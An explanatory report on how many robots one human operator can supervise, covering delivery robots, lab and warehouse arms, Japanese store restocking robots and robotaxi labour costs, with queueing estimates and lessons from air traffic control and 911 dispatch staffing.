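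A delivery robot that makes a wrong decision at a road crossing can end up in front of a car, so a company may want an operator to check every crossing. At 5 km/h, a robot takes about nine seconds to cross a 12-metre road. Twenty seconds of attention per crossing gives the operator time to look at the traffic first.

If a robot makes 12 crossings an hour and each takes 20 seconds of an operator's time, the robot needs 12 × 20 = 240 seconds, or four minutes, of that time every hour. One operator can then serve at most 60/4 = 15 robots, with no time left for other requests.

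Like fan-out, that limit assumes perfect timing. If robots reach the kerb at random times, the machine-repair model gives an average wait of about 52 seconds per crossing with 15 robots and 21 seconds with ten. At a junction with traffic lights, if the operator answers ten seconds too late for the green signal, the robot has to wait for the next one.

Now suppose the robot handles nine crossings in ten by itself. It then needs help with only 1.2 crossings an hour, which take 24 seconds in total, and the limit rises from 15 robots to 150. Robots also need help with blocked pavements and similar problems, so the last column of the table adds two minutes per robot per hour.

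| Crossings the robot handles alone | Operator time on crossings, per robot per hour | Limit from crossings only | Limit with two minutes of other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 s | 15 | 10 |
| Half | 120 s | 30 | 15 |
| Nine in ten | 24 s | 150 | 25 |
| 99 in 100 | 2.4 s | 1,500 | 29 |

With the other requests included, automating nine in ten crossings raises the limit two and a half times, not tenfold. Automating crossings almost perfectly adds only four more robots, because by then other problems take up nearly all of the operator's time. At that point, a company would gain more from reducing stuck wheels than from improving crossings further.

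The limit of 150 is also too high because the robot will probably leave the operator the hardest crossings, such as those where a lorry hides oncoming traffic. If each of these takes the operator a minute instead of 20 seconds, the limit from crossings alone falls to 50.

Twelve crossings an hour per robot is probably high for a fleet average, judging by Starship's figures. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Starship robots travel 10m km*, more than 2,000 robots were making 140,000 crossings a day by the time the company had made four million deliveries, some time after September 2022. That is at most 70 per robot on average, or about six an hour over a 12-hour day. If an operator spent 20 seconds on each crossing, the limit would be about 30 robots. But robots in storage or repair make no crossings, so those in use must average more.

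The same article reports that one Starship robot made 24 deliveries in 16 hours without human intervention or oversight. This was a company record, so it doesn't show how often operators usually helped.

### Blocked pavements and other people

Some requests take far longer than a crossing. BTW Media lists crowded patios, blocked ramps, delivery doors and roadworks as places where a robot might need help, and the supervisor might have to phone the restaurant or the customer. A five-minute call takes as much time as 15 crossings. If the robot has tipped over or broken down, the operator may have to send someone. *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026) reports that Coco has hired another company, Tyred, for emergency call-outs in Britain. These workers, like the field crews that rescue robotaxis, are usually not counted in the ratio.

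Passers-by do some of this work for free. Rojas cites a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot, and one then escorted it with their arms around it. People tend to post unusual events, so the videos can't show how often this happens. But when a stranger frees a robot before an operator answers, the company may record one fewer intervention than the robot needed.

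Other passers-by are hostile. Rash told Asplund in 2025 that Coco had seen almost no vandalism over millions of miles. He attributed this partly to cameras, a speaker and constant watching by operators. By October 2026, people in several US cities had kicked, beaten and defaced delivery robots, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). If constant watching does deter vandals, a company that raises its ratio by having operators respond only to requests loses some of that protection.

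Most pedestrians can step around a robot that stops on a narrow pavement, but a wheelchair user may have to turn back or go into the road, especially if the robot is on the only ramp. Rojas reports that researchers have seen stuck robots partly block paths until people helped them. A company that lets robots wait longer because they are small and slow shifts some of the burden onto people who can't get past.

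More operators won't necessarily prevent an obstruction. A widely shared video shows a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumping into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said nobody was controlling the robot remotely, Rojas reports. Its software was supposed to predict where pedestrians were going and give way to them, but the robot got in the man's way.

If the software treated this as giving way, nothing would have triggered a help request, and even a free operator might not have known that anything was wrong. A person watching the video might have stopped the robot, but companies give up continuous watching to reach ratios like 1:20. McClure (2026), in *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think*, complains more generally that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement. In those cases, too, a robot may carry on without asking for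 help.

The navigation model that Serve announced in December 2026 replaces hand-written rules with behaviour learned from data, which might make such mistakes rarer. The fall in interventions isn't evidence that they are rarer, though, because a robot that gets in someone's way without requesting help may not add to the count.

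## Why is it harder to supervise many robots that handle objects?

Robots that handle objects tend to fail sooner than vehicles do, and each failure usually takes a person longer to fix. A car or delivery robot mostly has to avoid touching things, but a robot arm has to touch them, and a cup can slip, tip over or jam in many ways.

Robots that handle objects also need a different kind of help. An operator can tell a robotaxi to go around a van and leave the driving to the car's software. But if a robot arm keeps failing to fit a lid, repeating the instruction doesn't help, and someone usually has to guide the gripper by teleoperation.

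Suppose a household robot works for 6 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of direct control. Its fan-out is 6/3 + 1 = 3. Doubling the time between failures or halving the time each fix takes would raise this to 5.

Even three robots are too many for one operator if they fail at random times. If each robot runs for an average of 6 minutes between failures and takes an average of 3 minutes to fix, the machine-repair model gives an average wait of 2.4 minutes before the operator starts on a failed robot. Only 1.6 of the three robots are working on average, and adding more robots cannot raise that number above 6/3 = 2.

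### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, two people supervised twelve robots that were learning laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. One person, the teleoperator, took control of robots through a virtual-reality headset. The other, the floor operator, rearranged the objects for each new attempt and pressed a key on a portable keyboard when a robot seemed about to fail. The robot then stopped, and its camera feed went to the teleoperator's headset. Software trained on the floor operator's earlier decisions could also request a takeover.

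The researchers divided the work this way because good teleoperation can take weeks or months to learn. In the test-tube task, for example, the teleoperator has to slow down for the insertion and lift the tube high enough to clear the rack. Having the teleoperator walk between robots and tidy up would waste that skill. The floor operator learns which mistakes the robots keep making and can set up scenes that trigger those mistakes.

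The robots improved a great deal, but because all the experiments used the same staffing, they don't show how much the division of roles contributed.

A person supervising twelve robots also may not be able to keep them all working. Before the extra training, robots failed at the refrigerator task four times in five, and an attempt took about 72 seconds. If all twelve had been doing this task, one would have failed about every 7.5 seconds. If the floor operator had needed 15 seconds for each reset, they could have kept fewer than six robots busy.

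This matters less during training than in a customer's kitchen. A failed attempt does little harm, and the teleoperator can choose to step in only where a demonstration would be most useful. A household robot needs help every time it drops a bowl of soup, and no floor operator is there to clean up.

### One person for the hard parts

Planning software can reduce the time a person spends on each robot by doing the easier parts of the task. *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. In its coffee-making task, the software picks up a coffee pod and carries it to the machine. A person then steers the gripper with a smartphone to insert the pod and close the lid. When the software detects that this is done, it takes back control, and the person moves on to the next robot in the queue.

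Their rule for the number of robots, N, is:

N ≥ 1 + R_H/R_T

R_H is the rate at which the person completes steps, and R_T is the rate at which the software gets one robot ready for the person. If the person takes 15 seconds and the software takes 60, R_H is four a minute and R_T is one a minute, so N must be at least five.

These rates are the inverses of interaction time and neglect time, so the right-hand side is the fan-out formula. This rule uses it to set a minimum number of robots, whereas fan-out is a maximum. Mandlekar and colleagues wanted to keep the person busy, and a waiting robot did little harm, especially in simulation. A company whose customers were waiting for those robots would have to treat the same number as a maximum.

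A second version of the rule allows for breaks:

N ≥ 1 + (R_H/R_T) × X/100

X is the percentage of time the person works. At 75%, the example needs four robots instead of five, because the software gets more work ready during breaks. This holds only if the breaks are short, because each robot can have only one step waiting. About a minute into a break, every robot in the example would be idle.

Fifteen people used the system with six simulated robots and also controlled single robots through whole tasks. In ten minutes with the system, they completed 2.6 times as many demonstrations of the coffee task as they did controlling one robot. They completed 4.5 times as many of putting a nut on a peg and 1.9 times as many of a three-piece assembly. The gains come partly from the software doing most of each task and partly from each person working with several robots, and the comparison doesn't separate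 the two.

People may have to do much more of the task with real robots than with simulated ones. The person's part made up about 15% of the recorded movement in the simulated coffee task, compared with about 60% on a real arm. If the person's share of the time is the same as their share of the movement, one person could keep six simulated arms going, but only one real arm.

### Four robots at once

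An operator can sometimes guide a robot arm without controlling its movements. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (Papallas and Dogar, 2019), an arm had to reach an object at the back of a crowded shelf. The operator clicked on an object in the way and then on where to push it, and software planned the movement. With this help, simulated robots succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the best software working alone.

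Papallas and Dogar then had one experienced operator guide four simulated robots at once. The robots succeeded in 60% of 40 attempts, compared with 70% when the operator guided them one at a time. The difference is only four successes, which could easily be chance.

The operator also spent longer on each problem, an average of 21 seconds instead of 13, and the robots waited about 15 seconds for input. The fan-out is roughly nine when calculated from the single-robot timings, but roughly seven from the timings with four robots. As in Olsen and Wood's races, timing the operator with one robot underestimated the time needed with a team.

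Sharing the operator may still be worthwhile. Each problem had a five-minute limit, so 20 problems could take up to 100 minutes if handled one at a time, but at most 25 minutes if handled four at a time.

### Six-second fixes in warehouses

Warehouse picking reaches higher ratios because a person can help each robot quickly. Plus One Robotics makes vision software for arms that pick parcels. When the software's confidence is too low to choose a parcel, a remote worker looks at the camera image and selects the next one for the arm to pick. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, says in Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* that this usually takes about six seconds. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of these workers reports being able to control 20 or more robots at once.

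Helping 20 robots for six seconds each takes two minutes, so each robot has to work alone for nearly that long. Nieves says the arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute. At that speed, the operator can keep up only if each robot needs help no more than about once every 48 picks. If each fix took three minutes of teleoperation instead, each robot would have to work alone for 57 minutes, or more than 1,400 picks.

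Many mistakes in parcel picking also do little harm. If an arm picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor can run backwards and drop them into a reject bin while the arm keeps working. A warehouse employee, who isn't counted in the operator-to-robot ratio, sorts them out by hand.

### Shop shelves in Japan

Some of the highest reported ratios for robot arms come from Japanese convenience stores. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes arms that restock drinks from the back room. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, an extract from a Rest of World report, describes around 60 people in Manila who monitor robots in more than 300 stores around the clock. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it.

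Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, which also draws on Rest of World, reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots and that they work autonomously 96% of the time. If the other 4% is time spent with an operator, 50 robots would need two operators working nonstop, so 1:50 can't be a sustained average.

Judging by the staffing figures, the ratio seems lower than 50 robots per operator. Sixty full-time workers can keep about 14 seats filled around the clock. If each of the 300 stores has one robot, each operator on duty covers about 21. If each robot takes 4% of an operator's time, 21 robots would take 84%, which is high but possible. The figure of 50 may describe quiet hours.

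The 4% might instead be the share of drinks that the robots need help with. NVIDIA, whose chips the robots use, cites an estimate by Telexistence that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. At that rate, each robot would need help 40 times a day, and an operator with 50 robots would get a request every 43 seconds. To keep up, the operator would have to recover a fallen can through a headset in less time than that.

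The task suits remote supervision in other ways. The robot moves cans and bottles between shelves in a back room, away from customers, and a dropped can rarely does much harm. Delays are also tolerable because the fridge still has drinks in it. In *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, Master Blaster (2026) says the robot's slowness should be fine as long as it restocks drinks faster than people buy them.

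But shop staff do some of the work that keeps the task simple. Master Blaster quotes an online commenter who claims to have worked with the robot. The commenter says they had to put a set number of items in specific spots on the shelf behind the robot, and that it failed often, each time requiring them to use an iPad or call someone. This is one anonymous comment, but it conflicts with the account in The Robot Report, in which remote staff deal with failures without help from shop staff. If shop staff often have to report or fix problems, the ratio of remote staff to robots understates how much human help the robots need.

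FamilyMart plans to start installing the robots in all its Japanese stores in 2027. The Robot Report puts the number of stores at 16,000. With one robot in each, a ratio of 1:50 would require 320 operators on duty, while 1:21 would require about 760.

### Homes and humanoids

A home has few of these advantages. The objects and rooms vary, people and pets get in the way, and a dropped glass can hurt someone. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it offered customers a remote expert to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. While the expert is controlling the robot, the ratio is 1:1.

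Humanoid robots are also starting to do varied work in shops. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes a shift that six Agibot robots worked in Shanghai in November 2026. They completed 1,730 tasks, or about one every five minutes per robot. Of these, 683 were greetings, which rarely require a person to step in. TechSpot notes that the account of the shift doesn't specify whether the robots had human assistance, so it can't be used to calculate an operator-to-robot ratio.

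Two of the six failed the company's assessment. One was a cleaning robot that came across a full bin, left its route and ended up outside the store. Like the Serve robot's collision with a mobility scooter, such a mistake may never trigger a help request.

### How quickly can learning lengthen neglect time?

The main argument for expecting much higher ratios is that robots can learn from each intervention, as they did in *Fleet-DAgger*. HELP measured the effect of this learning on real robot arms. The researchers started with π0.5, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and trained it further on each task.

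The table shows the estimated time the robots worked between failures, which is the average length of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that failed. It also shows what the fan-out would be if each failure needed three minutes of direct control.

| Task | Success rate | Time between failures | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% → 80% | 1.5 → 5.6 min | 1.5 → 2.9 |
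| Load a microplate reader | 30% → 90% | 2.0 → 13 min | 1.7 → 5.3 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% → 95% | 2.4 → 31 min | 1.8 → 11.4 |
| Put a beaker on a stirrer | 55% → 90% | 1.1 → 4.8 min | 1.4 → 2.6 |

These gains took only one or two rounds of training. If later rounds helped as much, neglect times would soon reach hours. But the 31-minute figure is uncertain, because all the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were few trials. A single extra failure could have halved the figure.

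The training required 230 to 652 human corrections per task. HELP used software to pick out the useful parts of the robots' unaided attempts and trained on those as well. This raised success rates 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the same number of corrections alone.

Robots can already run for longer on some tasks. The easiest task in *Reverse to Advance* reached a fan-out of about 119, partly because failures were quick to fix. The robots in HELP would also have a much higher fan-out if their failures took seconds to fix.

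Progress can also stall because of problems that more corrections won't fix. The success rate on the refrigerator task stayed at 80%, and the researchers suspect that the camera's viewpoint and the robot's mechanics limited it. Some skills are harder to learn. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained robots on one participant's ten minutes of demonstrations, the average success rate was 91% for the coffee task but 28% for the three-piece assembly.

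Nieves expects requests to keep falling as Plus One's software learns, but not to stop, because new packaging keeps arriving. His company sells human supervision, so he has an interest in saying this. Plus One also deliberately leaves some interventions out of the training data. If a box bursts open, for instance, the company doesn't want the robot to learn to put the loose contents on the conveyor one by one.

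The shop robots show no clear improvement, although Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that their operators' interventions also train the software. Telexistence had earlier said its robots worked without human help 98% of the time, according to the South China Morning Post, and the later figure is 96%. The robots may have moved into stores where the work is harder, or the two figures may measure different things.

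Learning will probably raise ratios fastest where robots repeat the same few tasks. Suppose a household robot fails once an hour at familiar chores but every two minutes at new ones. If new chores take up a tenth of its time, it will fail every 15 minutes on average. If each fix takes three minutes, its fan-out is about 6, compared with 21 if it did only familiar chores.

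## Why do companies want each person to cover more robots?

A driverless service saves on labour only if the people who support it cost less than the drivers they replace. Salvador (2026) reports in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the driver can account for more than half the total cost of a conventional taxi. Employing one remote operator per car would bring most of that cost back. Each additional car an operator covers lowers the operator cost per car, but the savings shrink quickly, and the time cars spend waiting for help eventually cancels them out.

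### What a higher ratio saves

Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour, including wages, benefits and a desk. With N robots per operator, each robot-hour costs 40/N dollars.

| Ratio | Operator cost per robot-hour | Saving compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $40.00 | |
| 1:3 | $13.33 | $26.67 |
| 1:10 | $4.00 | $9.33 |
| 1:20 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 1:40 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Going from 1:3 to 1:10 saves more than nine times as much as going from 1:20 to 1:40, which saves about a dollar an hour per robot. For a company with 3,000 robots each working 13 hours a day, that dollar still adds up to about $14 million a year. But a robot can earn much more than a dollar an hour, so a small increase in the time it spends waiting for an operator can cancel the saving.

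### When waiting costs more than operators

In the queue model's running example, one operator helps robots that work for an average of 30 minutes and then need 1.5 minutes of help. If a working robot earns $20 an hour, the company loses a share of that to time the robot spends waiting for the operator. The table leaves out the time robots spend getting help, which changes little with the size of the team.

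| Robots per operator | Share of time waiting | Operator cost | Lost earnings | Total per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | $4.00 | $0.59 | $4.59 |
| 15 | 6% | $2.67 | $1.24 | $3.91 |
| 20 | 12% | $2.00 | $2.34 | $4.34 |
| 30 | 31% | $1.33 | $6.12 | $7.45 |

The cheapest team has 15 robots. Going from 20 to 30 saves 67 cents in labour and loses $3.78 in earnings.

The best team size depends on what an hour of a robot's work is worth compared with an hour of an operator's. If each robot earned $5 an hour, the cheapest team would have 22 robots, and at $40 it would have 13. When robots earn less, a company loses less money while they wait, so it can use a larger team.

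When ten operators share a pool of 200 robots, wages and lost earnings come to $2.57 per robot-hour, compared with $4.34 for separate teams at the same 1:20 ratio. Hiring an eleventh operator lowers the total to $2.44, because shorter waits reduce lost earnings by more than the added wages. With 13 operators, the total is $2.65, eight cents more than with ten, but the average wait falls from 55 seconds to about five.

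On these assumptions, a company has no financial reason to go beyond about 1:18 until its robots need less help. When a company announces a higher ratio, both costs may have fallen if its software has improved. If it has only spread the same requests over fewer people, it may be losing money.

Lost earnings are harder to estimate in practice. A car that gets stuck at a quiet time might have had no passenger anyway. Streetsblog (2026) reports a study that found California's robotaxis drove about 45% of their miles empty. But a passenger who sits in a stopped car for ten minutes may want a refund and never book again, which would cost the company far more than ten minutes' earnings.

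### How field crews change the sums

DGITM, a directorate of the French transport ministry, compared the total cost of an automated service with the cost of the same service using drivers. Its model has ten cars, each with €50,000 of automation equipment and €12,000 a year in software and subscription fees. Remote operators earn 1.25 times a driver's wage. Field workers, who go out to cars that nobody can fix remotely, cost 1.5 times a driver's wage, including their equipment and travel.

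| Cars per remote operator | One field worker per three cars | One field worker per ten cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +91% | +63% |
| 2 | +36% | +8% |
| 3 | +17% | −11% |
| 5 | +3% | −26% |
| 10 | −9% | −37% |

With one operator per car, the automated service costs much more than the service with drivers, because the operator earns more than a driver and the company also has to pay for the equipment. Even with few field workers, the automated service becomes cheaper only when each operator covers about three cars.

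Field crews affect savings about as much as remote operators do. A company with ten cars per remote operator but only three per field worker saves 9%. If it swaps the two ratios, it saves 11%. A company that raises its published ratio by sending more problems to field crews may therefore save nothing.

DGITM also shows that reliable service is expensive for a small fleet. If each of the ten cars needs help once an hour and the company accepts being out of service 1% of the time, the automated service costs 13% less than one with drivers. If the company accepts only 0.01%, it needs four remote operators and three field workers, and the automated service costs 19% more than one with drivers.

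In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built a cost model from observations of working services, documents and interviews with 27 experts. They found that costs are very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale relatively quickly. After that, costs depend more on how much the cars are used. They advise companies to weigh any further savings on labour against the effects on passengers and workers.

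### Pony.ai's break-even

Pony.ai says its newest robotaxis break even in two Chinese cities. In Guangzhou, each car brought in RMB 299 a day after discounts and refunds, according to the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call*. In Shenzhen, the figure was RMB 338 in February 2026, from 23 orders a day averaging about RMB 14.70 each. *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* counts remote operations as a cost, along with depreciation, charging, maintenance, insurance, labour, parking and network infrastructure. It cites a "streamlined" ratio of remote assistants to vehicles as one reason the cars broke even.

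Pony.ai doesn't say what share of its costs goes to remote operations, but it can be roughly estimated. If a remote assistant costs RMB 50 an hour and the cars are in service 20 hours a day, supervision at a ratio of 1:30 costs RMB 33 per car per day, about a tenth of the Shenzhen revenue. At 1:10 it would cost RMB 100, or 30%, and at 1:3 it would take almost all the revenue. Pony.ai could not have broken even at the ratios of early robotaxi tests, when staff rode in the cars.

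A further rise from 1:30 to 1:60 would help much less, saving about RMB 17 per car per day. Pony.ai's fleet in China had averaged 15 orders per car per day for most of 2025, and raising that to 23 at Shenzhen prices adds about RMB 118. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that heavy use of the cars matters most. February may have been an unusually good month, because orders rose to 26 per car per day over the Chinese New Year holiday.

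Better software is at least part of the reason each person now covers more cars. A Pony.ai worker says in KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that the cars can now pass slow vehicles and street-cleaning trucks in situations where they used to need help. Cheaper hardware also contributed, since parts for the new model cost 70% less than those for the previous one.

Break-even here means a car covers its own costs. Pony.ai as a whole lost $61.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, shortly before it announced the Guangzhou result. The loss came mainly from research and other spending that doesn't depend on how many cars an assistant covers.

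Other robotaxi companies don't publish the share either, but Waymo's staffing figures allow an estimate. At $40 an hour, Waymo's roughly 70 on-duty operators would cost about $24.5 million a year, or $1.18 per trip (12 cents per mile). That is enough to be worth reducing, but the estimate leaves out most of the people who keep the cars running.

### The workers who remain

In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied what happens to a taxi driver's other tasks when software takes over the driving. They found three patterns. As Salvador explains, companies spread some tasks among several roles (distributing), combine others into a new or larger job (consolidating), and create roles to support the automated system (scaffolding). Where a taxi driver may clean the car, refuel it and help passengers between trips, a robotaxi company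 needs cleaners, charging staff and a support line.

Much of this work is physical and does not become cheaper when a remote operator covers more cars. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) describes depot workers who update, clean and retrieve Waymo's cars. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some of the workers who now clean and service the cars used to drive for Lyft.

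DGITM assumes each vehicle needs an extra hour of depot work per day for preparation, sensor cleaning and checks. If that hour costs $32 and the vehicle is in service for 16 hours, the extra work adds $2 per robot-hour, the same as remote operators cost at 1:20. At 1:40, remote operators cost only $1 per robot-hour, so a company might save more by designing sensors that clean themselves than by raising its ratio again.

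In the 2024 cost model, replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. Each remaining worker would then do the work of about two to four people in the taxi business. The total labor saving is large, but far smaller than one might expect from a ratio of 1:40.

### Paying operators less

A company can also spend less on operators without changing the ratio by hiring them where wages are lower. Goodall pointed out in 2020 that with one operator per vehicle, this would be the only way to save money on drivers. He gave the example of a licensed driver in India who monitors five taxis in the United States.

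Waymo employs about half its operators in the Philippines, through contractors. It doesn't publish their cost, but if it were $10 an hour, the annual bill for 70 operators on duty would be $15.3 million, compared with $24.5 million for an all-American staff. To save as much with only American staff, Waymo would have to raise its ratio from about 1:43 to 1:69.

Cheaper labour also weakens the case for a high ratio. In the example with one operator and no pooling, the cheapest team when labour costs $10 an hour has ten robots instead of 15, and the average wait is half as long. A company that moves the work abroad could therefore shorten waits at little cost by lowering its ratio.

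In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that a mix of local and international staff supports round-the-clock operations as the company expands around the world, and that having several sites provides a backup if one fails. It doesn't present the arrangement as a way to save money. The time difference could also help, since 2 am in San Francisco in winter is 6 pm in Manila.

According to the letter, the Philippine operators need a valid local driving licence, a clean driving record, a drug test and upper-intermediate English. They learn the road rules of the places where the cars operate, and Waymo retrains them every six months. They don't handle emergencies. Waymo also argues that distance matters little because its operators advise the cars but don't drive them, and because the extra signal delay is only about a tenth of a second each way.

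The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises safety, privacy and national security concerns about remote assistance, and overseas staffing has drawn particular criticism. Senators pressed Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, about overseas staffing at a hearing in February 2026, Futurism reports. The other six companies that Markey questioned all said that the operators who support their American vehicles work in the United States, and Tesla promoted this as an advantage.

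On safety, Waymo's argument about delay is fairly strong, because a tenth of a second hardly matters when deciding whether a road is closed. The wrong answer in the Austin school bus case came from Michigan, but one case can't show that the two groups are equally accurate, and the letter gives no error rates for any centre. Someone who has never driven in Texas might know the rule about school buses from training and still be slower to recognise a bus in a poor image.

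If overseas operators took nine seconds longer per request, the longer waits in the pool of ten would cost the company about 73 cents per robot-hour in lost earnings, roughly half of what it saves by paying $10 an hour instead of $40. But at that lower wage, two more operators would add only ten cents per robot-hour and would more than make up for the delay.

Privacy and security depend less on speed. Operators see streets, and presumably they also see inside the car for some tasks, such as checking whether it is clean. Waymo says it encrypts the connection, bans personal devices from the operations floor and gives each operator only the tools they are certified to use. These measures reduce the risk in any country, but American authorities have less power to investigate a contractor abroad if something goes wrong.

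The location of remote assistance jobs also affects who can take them. Remote assistance is one of the few new jobs for which driving experience is directly useful, but a driver who loses work in Phoenix can't easily take a job in the Philippines. Waymo's letter says its remote operators are few compared with the mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security staff it supports in the cities it serves. That is probably true, since cars have to be cleaned where they operate.

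### The costs that other people pay

When a company calculates its costs, it leaves out most of the harm that a waiting robot does to others. If each hour of waiting also costs other road users $60, a team of 15 robots costs them $3.72 per robot-hour, nearly as much as the $3.91 the company pays in wages and lost earnings. The combined cost is lowest with ten robots, but the company would still choose 15 because it doesn't pay the cost to other road users.

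Robotaxis also take up city staff time. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from an association of North American city transport officials, says cities generally fund their work on robotaxis from existing budgets and pull staff from other projects. Many cities charge fees on ride-hailing trips or shared scooters that could pay for such staff, but the guide describes no equivalent fee for robotaxis.

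The gap between a company's losses and the harm to the public is widest on rare bad days. If Waymo had lost 24 hours of earnings from all 829 cars in the area affected by the San Francisco power cut, at $20 per car per hour, it would have lost about $400,000. Keeping 50 more operators on duty all year in case of such a day would cost $17.5 million. On lost fares alone, it makes sense for the company to let the cars wait, even though one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

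When its cars block streets, Waymo risks stricter regulation as well as lost fares. After Waymos blocked streets again on 4 July 2026, Guillaud writes, San Francisco's mayor urged Congress to regulate robotaxis. Stricter rules could cost Waymo far more than a day's earnings. That risk gives the company a reason to prepare for bad days, but a weaker one than if it had to pay for each minute that its cars block a street.

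## What can air traffic control and emergency dispatch teach about staffing limits?

Air traffic managers can keep aircraft out of a busy controller's airspace, but emergency call centres can't stop people from calling, so they need spare staff. A robot company can use both methods by limiting the number of robots in service and keeping some operators free. Neither air traffic control nor emergency dispatch relies on a fixed ratio, because the same number of aircraft or calls can require very different amounts of work.

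### Limiting traffic before it arrives

Controllers divide the sky into blocks called sectors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, gives each sector an alert value called the Monitor Alert Parameter. If software predicts that the number of aircraft in a sector will reach this value, it alerts the local traffic managers. According to the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the value is a warning that service may become less efficient, so it isn't a strict maximum.

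From 1995 to 2018, the FAA based the value on the average time aircraft spent in the sector on weekdays between 7 am and 7 pm. These are some of the values in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014).

| Average time in sector | Alert value |
|---|---|
| 3 min | 5 aircraft |
| 6 min | 10 aircraft |
| 9 min | 15 aircraft |
| 12 min or more | 18 aircraft |

For flight times of up to 11 minutes, the table's values correspond to about 100 aircraft entering the sector per hour, or about 36 seconds of a controller's time for each aircraft.

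A sector that aircraft cross in six minutes might have an alert value of 10. If forecasters expect thunderstorms, managers might lower the value to 8, which allows only 80 aircraft an hour. If aircraft are due at a rate of 100 an hour between 5 and 5:30 pm, managers must reroute or delay ten of them. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, so managers should see the problem between 2:30 and 3:30 pm. Its 2014 order advised acting about an hour before the overload, so by 4 pm managers would start holding departures on the ground or sending flights around the sector.

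Managers could also split the sector between two controllers, but the gain depends on how they divide it. If every aircraft still crosses both halves, it spends three minutes in each. The old table then gives each half a value of 5, so the two controllers together can take no more traffic than one could. If managers split the sector by altitude and each aircraft stays in one half, each half keeps a value of 10, and the two controllers can take twice as much traffic as one.

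Afshar et al. (2016) noted criticism that the alert value was too simplistic to mark a sector's real limit. Ten aircraft cruising on parallel routes need less attention than ten climbing and descending across each other's paths, but the table didn't distinguish between them. In *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the FAA acknowledged that flight time didn't account for a sector's workload or complexity. It replaced the table with a workload model developed with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Managers can still adjust the result for weather, turbulence or failed navigation equipment.

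Traffic managers also have to keep a log of the most serious alerts for 45 days, including how the sector was staffed and what they did. If a sector overloads at the same time every day, they have to analyse why, and they may redraw its boundaries.

A controller can be overloaded while handling very few aircraft. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller, in Zurich, was working two positions while a colleague rested, and was occupied with a late arrival at a small airport. Maintenance work had also disabled the main telephone system and part of the collision warning system, so the accident doesn't show how much load alone increases errors. But an alert based on the number of aircraft would probably not have gone off, because there were so few.

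### Staffing for calls that can't be postponed

Call centres start from a target for how quickly they answer. Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards* sets out the US standard, which comes from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). A centre must answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, should answer 95% within 20 seconds, and should check its results at least monthly.

The exact numbers are partly a convention. NFPA Journal (2023), published by the National Fire Protection Association, reported that few dispatch centres seemed able to meet the time limits in the association's own standard, and that no scientific evidence showed those particular limits to be vital.

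To meet the target, a centre forecasts the calls for each hour and works out how many call takers it needs, often with the Erlang C queueing formula. The table assumes each call takes three minutes. The middle row uses 52 calls an hour, the 2024 average on the emergency lines in Oakland, California.

| Calls per hour | Call takers needed | Share of their time on calls | Answered within 15 s | Answered within 15 s by a fixed team of six |
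|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 31% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 52 | 6 | 43% | 96% | 96% |
| 80 | 8 | 50% | 96% | 76% |

If each level of demand lasts eight hours, the two schedules use the same number of staff hours. With the schedule that follows demand, staff answer 96% of the day's calls within 15 seconds, while the fixed team answers 86% and misses the standard. Even on the better schedule, call takers are free at least half the time, and this spare capacity is why callers rarely wait.

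The Oakland City Auditor's *Inadequate 9-1-1 Staffing and Outdated Beat Boundaries* (2025) found that the city's police call centre did not base its minimum staffing levels on recent call volume. These minimums were lowest between 5 and 8 am, as residents were waking up. In 2023, the centre answered 74% of calls within 15 seconds in the hour after 5 am, but only 35% in the hour after 8 am. The auditor recommended a staffing model based on call volume, such as the free software the state provides.

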